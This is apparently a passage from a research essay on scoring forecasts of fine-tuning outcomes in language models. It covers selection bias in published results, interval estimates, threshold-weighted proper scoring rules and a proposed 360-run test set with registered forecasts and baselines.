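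This design saves forecasters a lot of work but no computing, because someone has to train all 1,000 models to find the 50 surprises. Sampling before the results exist saves both work and computing. *Active Testing* (2021) proposes a method for deciding which test cases are worth finding the answer to. Choosing the cases where a model is least certain would normally exaggerate its error, because those cases tend to be harder than average, but weighting the cases suitably removes this bias too.

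In the example, a designer could train all 100 runs that B called risky and a random 90 of the other 900, with weights of 1 and 10. This takes 190 runs instead of 1,000, and B's expected score is still 0.034. But the 900 runs contain ten surprises that B failed to anticipate, and about a third of such samples would include none of them. B's score would then be 0.024, which would make B look more accurate than it is. Anyone who cares mainly about surprises that forecasters miss will have to train many runs that look harmless.

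### When the chance of inclusion is unknown

Weighting fails for published results because nobody knows how likely each run was to be published. In the earlier example, the publication filter left 20 surprising results and 19 ordinary ones. B's Brier score on a typical set like this would be about 0.25. Giving each ordinary result 20 times the weight of a surprising one would bring the score back to about 0.03, but a reader who sees only the 39 papers can't work out that the weight should be 20.

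The alternative is to report a range. In *Interval estimation of population means*, Aronow and Lee (2013) assume only that each case's chance of selection lies between two stated limits, and calculate the highest and lowest possible averages. They tried the method on a sample of needles from a syringe-tracking programme in New Haven. To find the top of the range for a Brier score, the scorer gives the largest weight to the cases with the largest errors and the smallest weight to the rest, tries every possible dividing line between the two groups, and keeps the highest average. To find the bottom, the scorer gives the largest weight to the cases with the smallest errors and keeps the lowest average.

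If we assume only that some of the 39 runs were up to 50 times as likely to appear as others, B's score could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.86. This range is nearly useless, but it accurately reflects how little the published results show on their own.

Further assumptions can narrow the range of possible values. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) does this with assumptions about the distribution of outcomes, such as symmetry. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) adds facts about the whole population, such as a survey's response rate. The equivalent for fine-tuning would be a laboratory stating how many runs it had done, even if it kept the results private.

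We could also assume that all surprising results had the same chance of publication, and that this was between 3 and 30 times the chance shared by all ordinary results. Researchers have estimated roughly these ratios for positive or significant results in social science. B's score would then lie between 0.025 and 0.13, and A's between 0.033 and 0.24. The ranges overlap, but B beats A at every ratio between 3 and 30. Published results may therefore be enough to rank two forecasters even when they aren't enough to measure how predictable fine-tuning is. The ranking depends on the published runs being typical of their group, which is doubtful for famous results.

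### Giving surprises more importance

A test can give surprises more importance without discarding the ordinary runs. The simplest way is to report surprising and ordinary runs separately and count the false alarms:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the 50 surprises | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Brier score on the 950 ordinary runs | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| Surprises given at least a 10% chance | 0 | 40 | 50 |
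| Ordinary runs given at least a 10% chance | 0 | 60 | 950 |
| Skill against "nothing unusual" | 0.05 | 0.32 | −14.4 |

The top row still favours C, so nobody should quote it without the other rows. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. The "nothing unusual" baseline gives every run a 0% chance of a surprise and has a Brier score of 0.05.

This baseline also protects well against padding. Adding the 9,000 recipe runs divides both B's score and the baseline's score by ten, so B's skill stays at 0.32, whereas its skill against the pooled base rate would rise from 0.29 to 0.32. But even A beats this baseline by knowing the base rate, so a test also needs harder baselines.

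A scoring rule can also penalize misses more heavily without rewarding exaggeration, if the penalty depends on a decision. Suppose a developer reviews a run whenever the forecast probability of a surprise is above a threshold θ. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, describe an "elementary" score for this situation:

- 2θ for a false alarm (a forecast above θ and no surprise)
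- 2(1 − θ) for a miss (a forecast below θ and a surprise)
- 0 if the decision was right

A forecast exactly equal to θ scores 2θ(1 − θ). With θ = 0.1, the penalty is 1.8 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm, so a miss counts nine times as much.

Honest forecasts still do best. If the real chance of a surprise is *p*, a forecast above θ has an expected penalty of 2θ(1 − *p*), and a forecast below it has an expected penalty of 2(1 − θ)*p*. The first is smaller exactly when *p* is greater than θ, so a forecaster can't gain by giving a forecast on the other side of θ from *p*. A forecaster can gain from dishonesty if the penalty for every surprising run is multiplied by a fixed number, as the earlier formula for the best dishonest forecast showed.

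These are the average scores on all 1,000 runs:

| Threshold | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.038 |

A score with one threshold depends only on whether a forecast is above or below that threshold. At 0.5, B scores no better than A, because B never forecasts above 40%. At 0.02, A's 5% and C's 90% count as the same forecast. The score is proper, meaning that honesty is never worse than any alternative, but it isn't strictly proper, because some dishonest forecasts do equally well.

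Averaging over many thresholds fixes this. For a weight function *v*(θ), the score is

*S* = ∫ *v*(θ) *S*θ dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1.

Weighting all thresholds equally gives exactly the Brier score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that any mixture of threshold scores with non-negative weights is proper, and strictly proper if nearly every threshold has a positive weight. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the Brier score gives a 90% threshold as much weight as a 5% one, even for someone who uses only one of them. A developer who would investigate at a 5% risk could reasonably put most of the weight on low thresholds and a little on the rest.

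Someone has to choose the weights before seeing the results, or they could pick the ones that favour their own forecaster. The rule also does not correct for selection bias. On the 50 surprises alone, C misses none of them at any threshold below 90%, so it gets a perfect score.

It can also be hard to tell good forecasters apart with weighted rules. Lerch and colleagues tried a similar rule for forecasts of numbers, which counts only the part of the scale above a high cut-off. In the simulation where the extremist had won on the highest 5% of observations, this rule ranked the forecasters correctly, giving the perfect forecast 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But a forecast using only the long-run average got 0.019, almost the same as the perfect one. In their statistical tests, weighted rules were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecaster. A weighted score is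 therefore useful alongside the Brier score but is a poor replacement for it.

### A specification for a small test set

A research group could build a useful test with somewhat more training than Hunter and colleagues' 240 runs. The exact numbers here are only a suggestion:

1. Write a list of 400 narrow datasets that at least two researchers consider worth forecasting, and publish its hash.
2. Draw 40 of them at random, so that each stands for ten.
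3. Add ten famous surprises and a closely matched partner for each. Report these 20 datasets separately and leave them out of the main score, because nobody knows their chance of inclusion.
4. Fine-tune two open models on all 60 datasets with three random seeds, which takes 360 runs, and on three neutral datasets as controls.
5. Ask ten yes-or-no questions about each pair of dataset and model, averaging the outcome over the seeds. One question should be whether the model learned its task. Another might be whether harmful answers to a named list of questions rose by more than 10 percentage points compared with the neutral runs.

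A separate panel first registers its forecasts. Each forecaster then gives 1,200 probabilities, 800 of which count towards the main score. A result is surprising if the panel gave what happened an average probability below 10%, so the absence of an expected effect can also qualify.

The neutral runs show how much any fine-tuning would have changed the model. In one of Hunter and colleagues' models, neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

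For each case, the group should record:

- **The data and who wrote it.** In an early version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on answers written by three other models. The resulting shifts followed the writer's own traits closely for one writer (a correlation of 0.90) and no better than chance for another.
- **The exact model and every training setting.** *TuneAhead* treats the settings as part of what the forecaster sees. When Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same ideas, 58 of 66 results nearly agreed, and some of the large differences came from vague descriptions that left choices open.
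- **The test questions, the judge and the cut-offs.** When Hunter and colleagues had a second model re-score 1,200 answers, its rank correlation with the first judge was 0.92 overall but only 0.69 for one trait.
- **The result for each seed**, including runs that crashed or failed to teach the task.
- **The chance of inclusion**, the date of each forecast, and the date when the result became public, which helps to detect leakage.

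Forecasters should see the data, model, settings and questions, but no results. A useful precaution in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* is to tell forecasters not to infer anything from the names or order of the experiments, from omissions, or from the possibility that someone has already run the experiments.

The scores could be compared with four baselines. The first predicts that the model will learn its task and otherwise stay the same. The second uses the base rate for each question, taken from a few pilot runs. The third predicts the average change in the same model's other runs, a method that beat Claude in Hunter and colleagues' study. The fourth uses the other model's result on the same data. That result isn't available before any training, but it gives a rough idea of how much a good forecaster could know.

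The main score would be the Brier score on the 800 questions from the random datasets, along with the skill against each baseline. If the group samples some datasets more heavily than others, it should weight the scores to correct for this. It should also report surprising and ordinary results separately, with hits and false alarms at a threshold chosen in advance. To check calibration, it should group answers by the forecaster's stated probability, as Tichy recommends, not by outcome.

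Questions about the same dataset are not independent, so the margins of error should be calculated by resampling whole datasets. Zhao and colleagues similarly kept related runs together when they calculated their margins of error. If 5% of the 800 results were surprising, the test would contain 40 surprises, perhaps from only ten or so datasets. That should be enough to distinguish a forecaster who catches most surprises from one who catches almost none, but not one who catches 70% from one who catches 60%.
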